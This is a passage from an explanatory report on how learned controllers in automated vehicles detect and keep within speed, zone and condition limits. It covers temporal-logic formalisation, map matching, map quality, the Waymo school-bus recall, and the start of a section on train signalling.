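# Keeping learned controllers within legal and safety limits when they know their situation only through their own sensors

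## The controller, the limit and the evidence

An automated vehicle senses its surroundings and drives, flies or steers itself for at least part of a journey. Cars are the most familiar example, but the term also covers drones, trains and aircraft that taxi by camera. Engineers used to write rules for how these vehicles behave, but increasingly they train a learned controller from recorded examples. People still set operating limits, which are bounds on the vehicle's behaviour that come from outside the system. For example, a legislature sets a speed limit, an aviation authority closes part of the airspace, or a safety engineer rules out driving in fog.

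To keep within an operating limit, the vehicle first has to detect that the limit applies. The limit in force is the speed limit that applies at a given place and time, whether or not any camera has picked up the sign. The vehicle's software infers this limit from images, an estimate of the vehicle's position and perhaps a stored map. The result is the detected limit, which is the only information about the limit that the vehicle's other systems receive. A problem arises when the detected limit differs from the limit in force and nothing on board reveals the difference.

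### The control loop

Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026), in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, describe the classical design of a self-driving car as a chain of modules. Cameras, radar, laser scanners, wheel encoders and satellite receivers collect raw data. Localisation combines these data with a map to estimate where the car is. Perception turns them into descriptions of the surroundings, such as a cyclist ahead, a free lane to the left or a round sign with the number 50. A prediction module forecasts where other road users will be over the next several seconds, a planning module picks a path and a speed, and a control module converts the plan into steering, throttle and braking. The cycle then repeats with new sensor data. Because each command changes how the car moves, it also affects the evidence the sensors collect next. For example, braking early gives the car more time to observe a sign.

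In a design of this kind, the speed limit is a number at a known point in the system. Perception or the map supplies the number, such as 50, and the planner reads it. An engineer can log the number, compare it with a second source or overwrite it.

Dividing a driving system into modules can cause problems where the modules meet. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers may tune a perception module for detection scores that have little to do with good driving, and that a planner may receive a late or simplified version of what the sensors registered. End-to-end learning addresses these problems by training the whole mapping from inputs to driving as one system, with corrections flowing back from the final driving error to the first layers that process the image. The early system ALVINN, and later PilotNet, demonstrated the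 narrowest form, in which a network turns a camera image directly into a steering command. Current systems more often produce a path for the next few seconds.

"End-to-end" describes how engineers train a system and does not specify what evidence the system receives, so an end-to-end system can still use a map. Guan and colleagues count detailed maps, route commands and written instructions among the possible inputs, and many of the systems they survey keep internal representations of lanes and objects.

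### What changes when the decision is learned

The first change is that engineers may no longer be able to see the limit in the controller. A network that maps images to a path need not store the number 50 anywhere. The sign may influence the path through millions of weights, or it may have no influence, and an engineer inspecting the output cannot easily tell which. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) lists this lack of interpretability as the main difficulty of a design that is otherwise simpler and has fewer parts.

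The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) sets vehicle rules that apply in Europe and well beyond it. Its *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) requires an assisted-driving system to continuously display the speed limit it has determined, so a car that complies must produce an explicit limit somewhere, however it generates its path. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe the 2024 version of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) as a single neural network that replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code. Yet Tesla refers to a "system-determined speed limit" and a "current maximum speed" in *Article 39*, its dossier seeking exemptions from the European rules, so even this system has explicit speed values that somebody could check.

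A second change is that the controller's behaviour comes from training, which usually begins with imitation. The network adjusts its weights until its output resembles what human drivers did in the same scene. Nebot and Berrio Perez note that imitation tends to reproduce human biases along with human skill. If a network learns from thousands of people who drove at 57 km/h on a 50 km/h street, nothing in that training pushes its speed down to 50.

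Another known weakness of imitation is that small errors can compound. Guan and colleagues describe how a small deviation takes the car into situations that are rare in the training data, where its next output is worse, and so on until it leaves the route or hits something. They also mention a related problem at junctions, where the same image can call for a left turn, a right turn or neither, depending on where the passenger wants to go. Researchers solved this by giving the network the route command as an extra input. Speed limits pose the same problem. Two streets can look identical but have limits of 30 and 50, so the controller cannot learn to tell them apart from images alone and must get the limit from another source.

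### Three questions

Whether a vehicle complies with a limit depends on which limit is in force, the vehicle's state (its speed, position and lane), and whether its command respects the limit.

For speed the three fit into one line. Let *L* be the limit in force, *d* the detected limit, *m* the speed the car measures and *v* its true speed. The law demands *v* ≤ *L*. The car has access to neither quantity and can only compare *m* with *d*. Its own check guarantees compliance when

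*v* ≤ *m* ≤ *d* ≤ *L*.

The right-hand link holds if the car has not overestimated the limit, the left-hand link if it has not underestimated its speed, and the middle one if the controller does as it is told. Take a 30 km/h zone and break the links one at a time:

- The car detects 50. It measures its speed exactly and holds 50 exactly. It is 20 km/h over the limit.
- The car detects 30 and its controller holds a measured 30. But a garage has fitted tyres with a circumference 10% larger than the speedometer assumes, and the true speed is 33.
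- The car detects 30 and measures its speed exactly, but the controller starts to brake only at the zone boundary. From 50 km/h, at a gentle 2 metres per second squared, it needs almost three seconds and about 31 metres to get down to 30, and it breaks the limit all the way.

A car that detects too low a limit, such as 30 km/h on a 50 km/h street, holds up traffic but stays within the law. A car that detects the wrong limit can also comply by luck, for example when a queue holds it to 20 km/h. A record of a car's speeds is therefore weak evidence of whether it determines limits correctly.

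*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) governs intelligent speed assistance, the system in new EU cars that determines the speed limit and warns or slows a speeding driver. It separately defines the "applicable" speed limit (*L*), the "perceived" speed limit (*d*) and the "speedometer speed" (*m*), and acknowledges that speedometer speed may differ from true speed, for instance after a change of tyres. The speed control function it describes is meant to keep speedometer speed at or below the perceived limit. By itself, this does not ensure that the speedometer shows the true speed or that the perceived limit matches the applicable one.

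UNECE makes the same distinction in the wording of Regulation 171. The system "shall aim to" determine the speed limit for its lane, but it "shall" keep the car from exceeding the current maximum, called the set speed, which comes from either the detected limit or the driver. The Regulation's introduction explains that the system must always meet a "shall" requirement, including in every relevant test, while circumstances can prevent it from meeting a "shall aim to" requirement. UNECE therefore treats staying within the set speed as something a manufacturer can guarantee, and knowing the legal limit as something it can only attempt. That seems right given the state of the technology, but it means a car can pass every mandatory speed test and still exceed the legal limit on the road.

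The questions are logically separate, but errors in answering them can share a cause. In a car that looks up its limit on a map, a position error of one street is an error about the vehicle's state that also causes an error about the limit.

### Limits, objectives and capabilities

Speed limits are the best-studied operating limits, but the same reasoning applies to others, such as limits on where a vehicle may drive. Nebot and Berrio Perez report that when the robotaxi company Waymo began its service in Austin in March 2025, it confined the cars to a geofenced zone, an area with a boundary set in software, and widened the zone as operating data came in. To stay within such a zone, the controller has to estimate its position rather than its speed. If the estimate puts the vehicle 10 metres inside the boundary but can be off by 15 metres, the vehicle may be 5 metres outside.

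A third kind is the condition limit, such as "not in fog". Such conditions make up much of a system's operational design domain (ODD). BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), following the engineering standard SAE J3016, defines the ODD as the conditions under which a system is designed to function, including environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions. Under the University of York's guidance *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment*, a developer should demonstrate that the vehicle drives safely inside these conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. Fog complicates detection because it impairs the cameras that should detect it.

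A condition limit is different from a limit of capability, which is a fact about what the machine can do. Tesla's manual warns that rain, snow, direct sun or fog "can significantly degrade performance". This weakness becomes an operating limit only when a regulator or safety engineer rules that the car must not drive itself in fog. A car can be capable of more than it is permitted to do, such as driving at 200 km/h where the law allows 30, and it can also be permitted to drive in rain that its cameras handle badly.

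A training objective is a score that engineers raise or lower on average over many examples, whereas an operating limit applies on every occasion. The second stage of training that Nebot and Berrio Perez describe, reinforcement learning, can reward legality along with collision avoidance, stability and a low rate of human intervention. This should make speeding rarer, but the reward is a sum, so a gain in smoothness can outweigh the penalty for a little speeding.

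Tesla goes further and argues that its network, which imitates good human driving through continuous probabilistic optimisation, is incompatible with deterministic rules. The company makes this argument in support of its own exemptions, and it does not show that a rule cannot limit speed. The way a network chooses a path does not determine whether a separate component can then cap the speed along it.

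### Assistance and driverless operation

Responsibility for a wrongly detected limit depends on who is supervising. In driver assistance, a person watches the road throughout and is responsible for the car, even while the system steers and brakes. Regulation 171 covers these systems, which correspond to SAE level 2. At levels 3 to 5, the system handles every situation reasonably expected within its ODD and may allow the driver to disengage. In driverless operation, nobody on board has the job of catching its mistakes. Tesla correctly stresses that the level describes how the manufacturer divides responsibility and does not measure technical ability. The same network could therefore run under either arrangement.

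Regulators rely heavily on the supervising driver. UNECE accepts that full compliance with the traffic rules of many countries may not be achievable, and treats the driver's involvement as compensating for this. An Estonian official gave Claims Journal (2026) a similar reason for approving Tesla's system despite worries about speeding. How well this works depends on the driver's attention, however, and the FIA, the international motoring federation, warns in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that people mistake hands-free assistance for self-driving and watch the road less.

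Rules for cars without that backstop are new. A UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). At the end of July, the United Nations (2026) was still circulating the UN Regulation as a draft, with a period for countries to object.

### A sign behind a van

Suppose a car is driving at the 50 km/h limit when it enters a 30 km/h zone. The only sign at the entrance is on the right-hand pavement, and a parked van hides it completely from the road.

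The van hardly affects a car with a current map and a good position estimate. The map shows the zone boundary, so the car can start braking about 31 metres ahead and cross the line at 30. This depends on the map being current and the position estimate being good. A map made before the council created the zone would show a limit of 50.

A car that relies only on cameras correctly reads a 50 sign, but a van then hides a 30 sign from view. The camera images would be much the same if there were no sign behind the van, so the detected limit stays at 50. The car measures its speed correctly and its controller holds the set speed exactly, but at 50 it is two-thirds over the limit and has almost three times the kinetic energy it would have at 30. A narrow carriageway or a row of front doors may hint at a lower limit, and how much weight to give such hints is a question of probability.

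Few real cars have as little evidence as a camera-only car. Nebot and Berrio Perez write that Tesla's robotaxi relies "exclusively on cameras", but they are contrasting cameras with laser scanners and radar. Tesla lists satellite positioning among the sensors of its supervised system, and Claims Journal reports that the system detects speed limits from cameras and map data together. The European Commission regards the combination of cameras, satellite positioning and an up-to-date map as the state of the art. A better-equipped car approaches the camera-only case whenever its map is out of date or its position is uncertain.

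InsideEVs reports that when the speed limit is unknown, the display in European Teslas shows the system's best guess with a small question mark, which a supervising driver can act on. But the camera-only car behind the van may have no reason to show a question mark, because it read the last sign correctly and has detected nothing since that contradicts it.

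## Which limit is in force

People use "speed limit" for at least five different numbers. Suppose a car with a learned controller drives from Wallonia into Flanders on a country road one Sunday. The standard limit outside built-up areas is 90 km/h in Wallonia and 70 in Flanders, according to The Brussels Times' *Want to stay safe on Belgian roads?* Just past the border, a 50 sign has a plate restricting it to school hours. The car's map wrongly places this stretch in Wallonia. A lorry ahead has a round sticker on its tailgate showing its own maximum speed, 80. The camera software mistakes the sticker for a road sign, and the car gives a fresh sign reading priority over the map. The driver has also set a speed margin of 10%.

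| Quantity | Definition | Value in km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Limit in force | The limit that legally binds this vehicle at this place and time | 70 |
| Posted limit | The number on the last roadside sign the vehicle passed | 50 |
| Stored limit | The number in the map for the road where the vehicle places itself | 90 |
| Detected limit | The limit the vehicle believes to be in force | 80 |
| Set speed | The highest speed the controller may currently drive | 88 |

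At 88 km/h the car is 18 km/h over the 70 km/h limit. The table also matters to testers, because anyone who checks the detected limit against the nearest sign would expect 50 km/h here and fail a car that had correctly worked out 70 km/h.

### Why a sign is not the limit

The general speed limit in Brussels is 30 km/h, with 50 or 70 on certain major roads and 20 in residential zones, according to the Brussels-Capital Region's *Brussels, City 30*. Two streets with no sign in view can therefore have limits of 20 and 30, depending on which signs the car passed several corners earlier.

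A zone sign applies until another sign cancels it. FEBIAC's *Road traffic regulations and the various zones*, a guide from the Belgian car industry's federation, explains that a 30 zone covers all streets and junctions between its start and end signs. Under the Dutch rules in iTheorie's *Use of road signs*, an ordinary speed limit ends at the next junction unless the authorities repeat the sign. Software that reads the number 30 but misses the word "zone" will therefore drop the limit at the next junction. A car that starts from a garage inside the zone has passed no zone sign on that trip, so it needs a map or a memory of how it got there.

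The end sign gives no new number either. OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Road signs in Belgium/F Direction and information signs* tells volunteers who edit a public map to enter 50, the default for built-up areas, after the end of a 30 zone in a Flemish built-up area, unless another sign applies.

Some speed limits have no numbered sign, even where they begin. In Belgium, a blue sign with a white cyclist and a red car marks a bicycle zone, where the limit is 30 km/h. On some roads, markings alone set the limit. *Wallonia introduces 70 km/h speed limit on roads with bike paths* (newmobility.news, 2023) reports a 70 km/h limit for the central lane of roads with marked strips for cyclists on both sides.

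Limits can also depend on the time, the weather and the vehicle. Some Belgian school signs light up at certain hours and impose a 30 km/h limit only then. In France, rain lowers the standard motorway limit from 130 km/h to 110. Vias, the Belgian road-safety institute, lists a maximum of 25 km/h for class A mopeds and 90 km/h for vehicles over 3.5 tonnes. Brussels exempts trams and snow ploughs from its 30 km/h limit, and exempts emergency vehicles only while they are on an emergency mission.

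Legislators can change the limit without anyone changing a sign. On 1 June 2027, four new Belgian codes will replace the 1976 highway code, which has been modified more than 120 times according to Vias institute's *Code de la voie publique* (2024). Under the new Walloon rules, a 30 km/h limit will apply on every raised road device, such as a speed hump, even where there is no sign. A camera system that looks only for signs will miss the limit on unsigned devices, even if it reads every sign correctly.

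Signs still have legal force, so a missing one can matter. Speed checks once caught around 100 drivers in a 30 zone in Schaerbeek, part of Brussels, where the authorities had failed to put up signs at the entrance. The drivers probably would not have to pay, according to The Brussels Times' *Speed limits*. The sign behind the parked van, by contrast, was in the right place and still applied, but the two streets may look the same to a camera.

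### Writing a rule that a computer can check

Once somebody has settled what the law requires, an engineer can write it as a formula. Temporal logic is ordinary logic with extra symbols for time. *Correct by Design Coordination of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2022), for instance, uses linear temporal logic, with one symbol for "always" and another for "at the next step". Signal temporal logic (STL) works directly on quantities that vary over time, such as speed. In STL the general rule for a speed limit is:

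□ ( applies(*r*, *p*(*t*), *t*) → *v*(*t*) ≤ *L*(*r*) )

The square □ means "always", at every time *t* of the journey. The letter *r* stands for a rule, such as "30 in this zone", and *p*(*t*) is the vehicle's position at time *t*, including its lane. The expression "applies" is true if rule *r* binds the vehicle at that position and time. The arrow means "if ..., then ...", *v*(*t*) is the true speed and *L*(*r*) is the limit the rule sets. The whole formula means that whenever rule *r* applies at the vehicle's position and time, the vehicle's true speed is at most *L*(*r*).

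STL can also give the degree to which a vehicle keeps or breaks the rule, called the robustness value and written ρ. For the comparison *v* ≤ *L*, the robustness at one moment is simply *L* − *v*. When the rule does not apply, the speed cannot break it, so the value at that moment is plus infinity. "Always" takes the smallest value in the whole trace, because a single bad moment is enough to break the rule:

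ρ = minimum of *L*(*r*) − *v*(*t*) over all times *t* at which *r* applies.

Suppose a car brakes from 50 km/h as it approaches a 30 km/h zone and crosses the boundary just before the third second. In the table, the 50 km/h limit applies before the boundary and the 30 km/h limit after it.

| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (km/h) | 50 | 46 | 39 | 32 | 29 | 28 |
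| Limit in force (km/h) | 50 | 50 | 50 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Limit minus speed | 0 | 4 | 11 | −2 | 1 | 2 |

The robustness of the 50 rule is 0 and that of the 30 rule is −2. The robustness of both rules together is the smaller of the two, −2, which means the car exceeded the limit by at most 2 km/h. If it had started braking earlier and driven 46, 39, 32, 29, 28 and 28 km/h at the same six times, the robustness would have been +1. It would then have complied even if its speedometer had read 1 km/h too low throughout. Engineers can also use ρ as a score when they train a controller.

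The robustness value does not reflect how long a violation lasts. A car that is 2 km/h over the limit for one second gets the same −2 as a car that is 2 km/h over for an hour. The value also depends on which of the five numbers the engineer uses for *L*. For example, the car at the Flemish border, holding 88 km/h, has a robustness of 0 against its set speed and −18 against the limit in force.

Deciding whether a rule applies is harder than calculating how close the vehicle is to the limit. Some operating limits avoid that difficulty because the vehicle measures the relevant quantity directly. In *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems*, Torens, Gupta and colleagues studied a drone whose camera software looks for people on a landing spot. They allowed the software to operate only at altitudes of 20 to 50 metres, at speeds up to 10 metres per second,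 and with pitch and roll within 10 degrees, because they had recorded its training images under those conditions. A program translated each limit into an automatic check, which the team ran on log files. But they point out that a formal description can include a road type such as "cobblestone" even though a sensor may struggle to distinguish cobblestone from concrete. Rules for residential zones have the same problem, because it is hard for a car to sense whether it is in one.

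### Vague terms, exceptions and conflicts

Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, call traffic rules fuzzy and not well defined. They found no consistent set of machine-readable rules for any particular driving domain, so they wrote one for dual carriageways and evaluated it on a public dataset. Matthias Althoff, Albert Rizaldi and other colleagues faced the same problem in 2017, because a monitoring program receives positions, velocities and accelerations, while the law uses phrases such as "safe distance". They first wrote the rules using the vague phrases, then gave each phrase an exact definition that they could verify with a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Althoff's group later worked on rules for interstates and intersections, according to the reference list in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications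 in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025).

Even speed limits can be vague. The new Walloon rules set the maximum in "encounter zones", which pedestrians and vehicles share, at walking pace. An engineer has to decide whether *L*(*r*) is 4, 5 or 6 km/h, which is a legal choice that a court might disagree with. *Correct by Design Coordination* suggests that lawmakers write this way because people have to be able to apply traffic rules reliably, so the rules depend more on how things are arranged on the road than on exact measurements.

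Exceptions add conditions to the formula for when a limit applies. Because emergency vehicles are exempt, the formula for an ambulance must include whether it is on a mission, which can't be determined from roadside signs or a map. Forgetting an exception makes the formula stricter than the law, but making one too broad is worse because the formula is then looser than the law.

Rules can also conflict. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes turning traffic rules into timed automata, which are diagrams of states and transitions with clocks attached, and running several in parallel to find possible conflicts. To resolve conflicts, Andrea Censi and co-authors proposed "rulebooks" in 2019. A rulebook scores how badly a planned path would break each rule, and ranks some rules above others. If the car has to break a rule, it breaks the lower-ranking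 one, for example by crossing a solid line to avoid a pedestrian. The ranking can be partial, so designers don't have to compare every pair of rules, but they do have to rank the important pairs correctly. A wrong ranking may do no harm until both rules apply at once.

### Signs meant for somebody else

The 80 sticker on the lorry is correct for the lorry. A camera system could avoid the mistake by ignoring every number attached to a moving vehicle, but ignoring all signs on vehicles would be dangerous in the United States, where school buses have stop signs on folding arms. *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter from the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), counts signs and signals mounted on school buses as traffic control devices.

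A sign for an exit lane is harder because it is a genuine road sign. Suppose a 70 km/h sign stands where an exit leaves a Belgian motorway with a limit of 120 km/h. A car that stays on the motorway can read the sign perfectly and still get the limit wrong. It must also know which lane it is in and which lane the sign governs. A sideways position error of 5 metres is more than the width of a lane, though the same error along the road hardly matters. Obeying the 70 sign would keep the car within the legal limit, but braking suddenly in 120 km/h traffic could cause a crash.

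A car needs both its map and its camera to determine the limit in a school zone that is active only while its lights flash. OpenStreetMap's editors store the normal limit, usually 50, and a tag that marks it as variable because of a school zone. The map therefore shows where to look for the lights, and the camera has to detect whether they are on. If a bus hides the sign, the camera doesn't help, as with the sign behind the van. A cautious design would drive at 30 until it had a clear view of the unlit sign, which would mean some needlessly slow driving at night.

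On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car struck and slightly injured a child who ran out from behind a double-parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo said the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit the child. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation that includes whether Waymo's cars obey posted speed limits in school zones, according to Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*.

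### The Waymo school-bus recall

All 50 US states require vehicles to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). In the formula, *L*(*r*) is then 0 km/h, and the place where the rule applies moves with the bus. No map can store that limit, so Waymo's cars, which have both maps and several kinds of sensor, must observe it as they drive.

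NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's account of what went wrong. Waymo's driving software has long included features to keep its cars from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. On 20 August 2025 the company released a version that changed how the system predicts what other road users will do, and by mid-September it had deployed that version widely. Some cars then stopped, or began to stop, for a school bus, but the software wrongly determined that they were blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The cars drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

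The cars recognised the bus and began to obey the rule, but failed when avoiding an obstruction took priority over remaining stationary. If remaining stationary had ranked strictly higher, the faulty prediction could not have set the cars moving in this way.

The first event Waymo knows of was on 22 September, when one of its cars slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then proceeded before the stop arm had retracted. The same day, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street beside a stopped school bus, halted, and then drove around the front of the bus, close to students getting off, and past the extended stop arm on the other side. It is unclear whether these were the same event. NHTSA opened an investigation (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025) on 17 October after a media report on the Atlanta incident. The agency judged it highly likely that there had been other such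 incidents, because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October, and the company installed a fix in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It linked 12 citations to the fault, all dated between 25 September and 14 November, and reported no collisions. On 10 December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. They all already had the new software, so the recall was a formal record of the defect and its remedy, and no car had to go to a workshop.

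The violations continued. On 20 November the school district in Austin, Texas, asked Waymo to stop operating while students were getting on and off buses, and Waymo refused. On 1 December a Waymo car passed a stopped Austin bus whose red lights had been flashing for almost a minute, according to the district's police chief in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* (2025). It was Waymo's 20th citation there that school year. Waymo also tested two cars for four hours with seven of the district's buses, after which there were "another two or three violations", according to an Austin official quoted in School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. Blad reported 23 incidents in Austin by late January 2026, and nine in Atlanta since May 2025.

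One of these later incidents had a different cause from the one given in the recall. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and can recommend changes but not order them. At about 7:55 on the clear morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for an Austin school bus that was picking up students. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The bus's red lights were flashing and both its stop arms were out, but the assistant replied "No", and the car drove past.

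This time the system was uncertain which limit applied and a person gave it the wrong answer, so a perfect ranking of rules would not have helped. In an information request on 3 December, NHTSA had already told Waymo to describe the criteria that the software or a remote assistant uses to decide that a car may proceed. The fix Waymo described in its recall mainly addressed priorities, although it also included other improvements around school buses.

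On 12 January, five human drivers in passenger vehicles also broke the rule by passing the same bus. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports a statement by Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, that the company is confident its cars are safer than people around school buses. He also told a local station that the cars safely handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week. If Waymo's figure is right, the known violations are a tiny share of the total. However, Austin's school police told The Texas Tribune (2026) that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket. A ticket affects one driver, whereas a fault in shared software can recur in any car in the fleet until the company corrects it.

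In November 2026 NHTSA opened another inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had fixed the problem. It said most of the incidents happened after Waymo reported that the remedy was complete (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

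Similar faults have appeared with other temporary limits. In June 2026 Waymo recalled its software because cars could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the system may have either wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards or failed to recognise the construction zone. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports two more recalls in November, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where police or other emergency personnel direct traffic. The junction recall followed a collision in which a car had been obeying an officer's directions when something briefly hid the officer from view.

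## Finding the limit from a map and a position

A map can hold most limits that stay in one place, but it cannot show whether a school bus has its stop arm out. A car that works from a map estimates where it is and looks up the limit for that spot, so it doesn't need to see a sign.

Suppose a car is on a Belgian motorway with a limit of 120 km/h, and a service road with a limit of 50 runs parallel to it, 20 metres away. Finding the limit takes six steps:

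1. Map makers survey the roads. They drive them with camera cars and take over records from road authorities.
2. They divide the road network into segments and attach a limit to each one, starting a new segment wherever the limit changes.
3. The car estimates its position and heading.
4. Map-matching software picks the segment that the car is most probably on.
5. The software reads the limit stored for that segment, in this case 120.
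6. It follows the road ahead on the map to the next change, perhaps a 90 limit in 800 metres, and passes the new limit and the distance to the planner.

Map makers do the surveying and attaching in advance, sometimes months before the trip. The car repeats the other steps continually as it drives.

A map needs more than one speed limit per road segment because limits can depend on the vehicle. TomTom's *Why quality of digital maps matters for Intelligent Speed Assistance (ISA) compliance* describes map entries that give the legal limit for a road segment and a vehicle type. *Digital Map Quality Assessment Framework for In-Vehicle Intelligent Speed Assistance (ISA) Systems* (van der Laan, de Laine and Leonard, 2025), a guideline from the industry association TISA, also distinguishes three kinds of limit: explicit limits, which a sign shows as a number; implicit limits, such as the default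 in a built-up area; and conditional limits, such as one that applies during school hours. The map maker can work out an implicit limit in advance, but for a conditional limit the map has to store the condition as well.

Implicit limits, which have no explicit sign, are a good reason to use a map. The map company HERE says they make up as much as 60% of limits. But HERE sells maps for this purpose, and 60% is a maximum, so the share could be much lower in some countries.

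A map also gives the limit before the sign comes into view, so it helps when a parked van hides the sign. If the map stores "default outside built-up areas, Flanders" instead of 70, a single edit can apply a change in the law to every road with that entry. An authority can audit the map against its own register without driving the roads.

### Which road the car is on

Engineers can measure the error in a car's position estimate. They can fit the car with a much better reference receiver, drive it for a month, and report how often the ordinary estimate was wrong and by how many metres.

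A satellite receiver measures how long signals take to arrive from at least four satellites and calculates its position from the delays. Under an open sky, the calculated position is usually within a few metres of the true one. Between tall buildings, some signals arrive only after bouncing off a wall. The detour makes the satellite seem farther away than it is, so the calculated position can be wrong by tens of metres.

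Matching features to a detailed map is more precise. A laser scanner (lidar) measures the distance to kerbs, poles and walls, or a camera picks out lane markings, and software shifts and turns the measured pattern until it fits the stored one. As a rule of thumb, lidar with an up-to-date map is accurate to within about ten centimetres, and cameras are somewhat less accurate. But someone must first survey the street in that detail, and the method works less well in a long, featureless tunnel or when snow covers the kerbs. Cars therefore often combine methods. *Quality and Trust Indicators of Digital Road Infrastructure Data Are Essential* (van de Sluis, Altgassen and Schackmann) describes satellite positioning as one of several inputs that together can identify the car's lane.

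An error of a few metres rarely matters on an isolated country road, but it does on the motorway with the service road beside it. Map-matching software scores each candidate road by how well it explains the measured position. If the position errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, a road at distance *d* from the measured position gets a score proportional to

exp(−*d*² / 2σ²).

Suppose the receiver places the car between the two roads, 8 metres from the motorway and 12 metres from the service road. With σ at 5 metres, the motorway scores 0.28 and the service road 0.056, so the odds are about 5 to 1 in favour of the motorway. If both roads were equally likely beforehand, the car is on the service road in about one case in six, and the software would then return 120 km/h on a 50 km/h road. With σ at 10 metres, the odds fall to 1.5 to 1, little better than a guess. With lidar matching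 and σ at 0.1 metres, the problem practically disappears, because the position would fall on one road or the other.

The software can also use the car's route so far. The car's heading doesn't help on parallel roads, but the car can only have reached the service road by taking an exit. If one driver in ten takes that exit, odds of 5 to 1 against the service road rise to about 45 to 1. Further position readings help less, because a reflection off the same wall may push ten readings taken in ten seconds in the same direction. If the software treated those readings as independent, it could wrongly raise the odds from 5 to 1 to millions to one.

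Satellite signals can also be lost or faked. In a tunnel, or near a jammer that drowns out the signals, the car has to estimate its position by counting wheel turns from its last good position, and the error grows with the distance it drives. The receiver can report that it has lost the signal, but spoofing is harder to notice because a transmitter imitates the satellites and the receiver calculates a false position from signals that look normal. Moving the apparent position 20 metres sideways would be enough to swap the 120 and 50 limits.

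### How wrong the map is

A car with an exact position still gets the wrong limit if the map entry is wrong. Van de Sluis and colleagues at the Dutch research institute TNO warn that map data can be inaccurate or outdated, or can lack details such as the times of day, vehicle types or weather conditions to which a limit applies.

If authorities change 4% of a region's limits each year, and each change takes six months to reach the car, about 2% of the car's map entries are out of date at any moment. The problem is worse for temporary limits. A two-week limit for roadworks will end before a map with a six-month delay can show it, and if a survey car passed during those two weeks, the map may show the limit long after the roadworks have ended.

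New roads cause a different error. If a road is missing from the map, the software should report that the limit is unknown. But software that always picks the nearest mapped segment will match the car to an older road nearby and return that road's limit, with no sign of an error.

To measure such errors, testers have to agree on what to count. Van der Laan and colleagues wrote their guideline because the industry understands map testing less well than camera testing, so two assessors could reach different results for the same map. Their example methods include precision, which for speed limits is the share of the map's entries that are right, and recall, the share of the real limits that the map lists correctly. Suppose a test route has 100 limits, and the map lists 95, of which 90 are right. Its precision is about 95% and its recall is 90%. A map maker could raise precision by deleting every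 doubtful entry, but recall would fall if some of those entries were right, so a buyer needs both figures.

The guideline also counts repeated signs for the same limit as one. If it counted every sign, a map that matched ten 120 signs on a motorway but had the wrong limit for one roadworks sign would score 10 out of 11 instead of 1 out of 2. Scoring by distance would inflate the result even more. A map that misses a 300-metre school zone on a 50-kilometre trip but is otherwise correct would score 99.4%.

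Software delays matter too, because the car keeps moving while it fetches a limit. If that takes half a second, a car at 50 km/h travels another 7 metres. Van der Laan and colleagues therefore look at both the map and the software that delivers it.

Some of the remaining uncertainty comes from the law. According to the guideline, the EU rules for intelligent speed assistance don't adequately define three things: speed limits that the system assumes, roadworks limits that arrive by radio, and how a car determines which country it is in. The EU's 90% accuracy requirement applies to the whole speed-assistance system, including any camera, so it sets no minimum for the map alone. The guideline includes an attempt to work out what the map has to achieve, but map makers don't have to follow it.

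Better records from road authorities would shorten the delay. Under an EU regulation that applies from January 2025, holders of speed-limit data must make it accessible through national portals, and providers of traffic information must use it once it reaches a minimum quality. TISA's *RTTI 5-Star Rating Framework* grades road operators' information on accuracy, completeness and timeliness. Even if the authorities' data were perfect and arrived instantly, a car with a good position estimate might still get the limit wrong. Railways come closest to these conditions.

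### Trains that receive their limits from the signalling system

In the European Train Control System (ETCS), the signalling system sends each train its speed limits and the distance it may travel. An onboard computer monitors the train's speed and position, and brakes if the driver doesn't.

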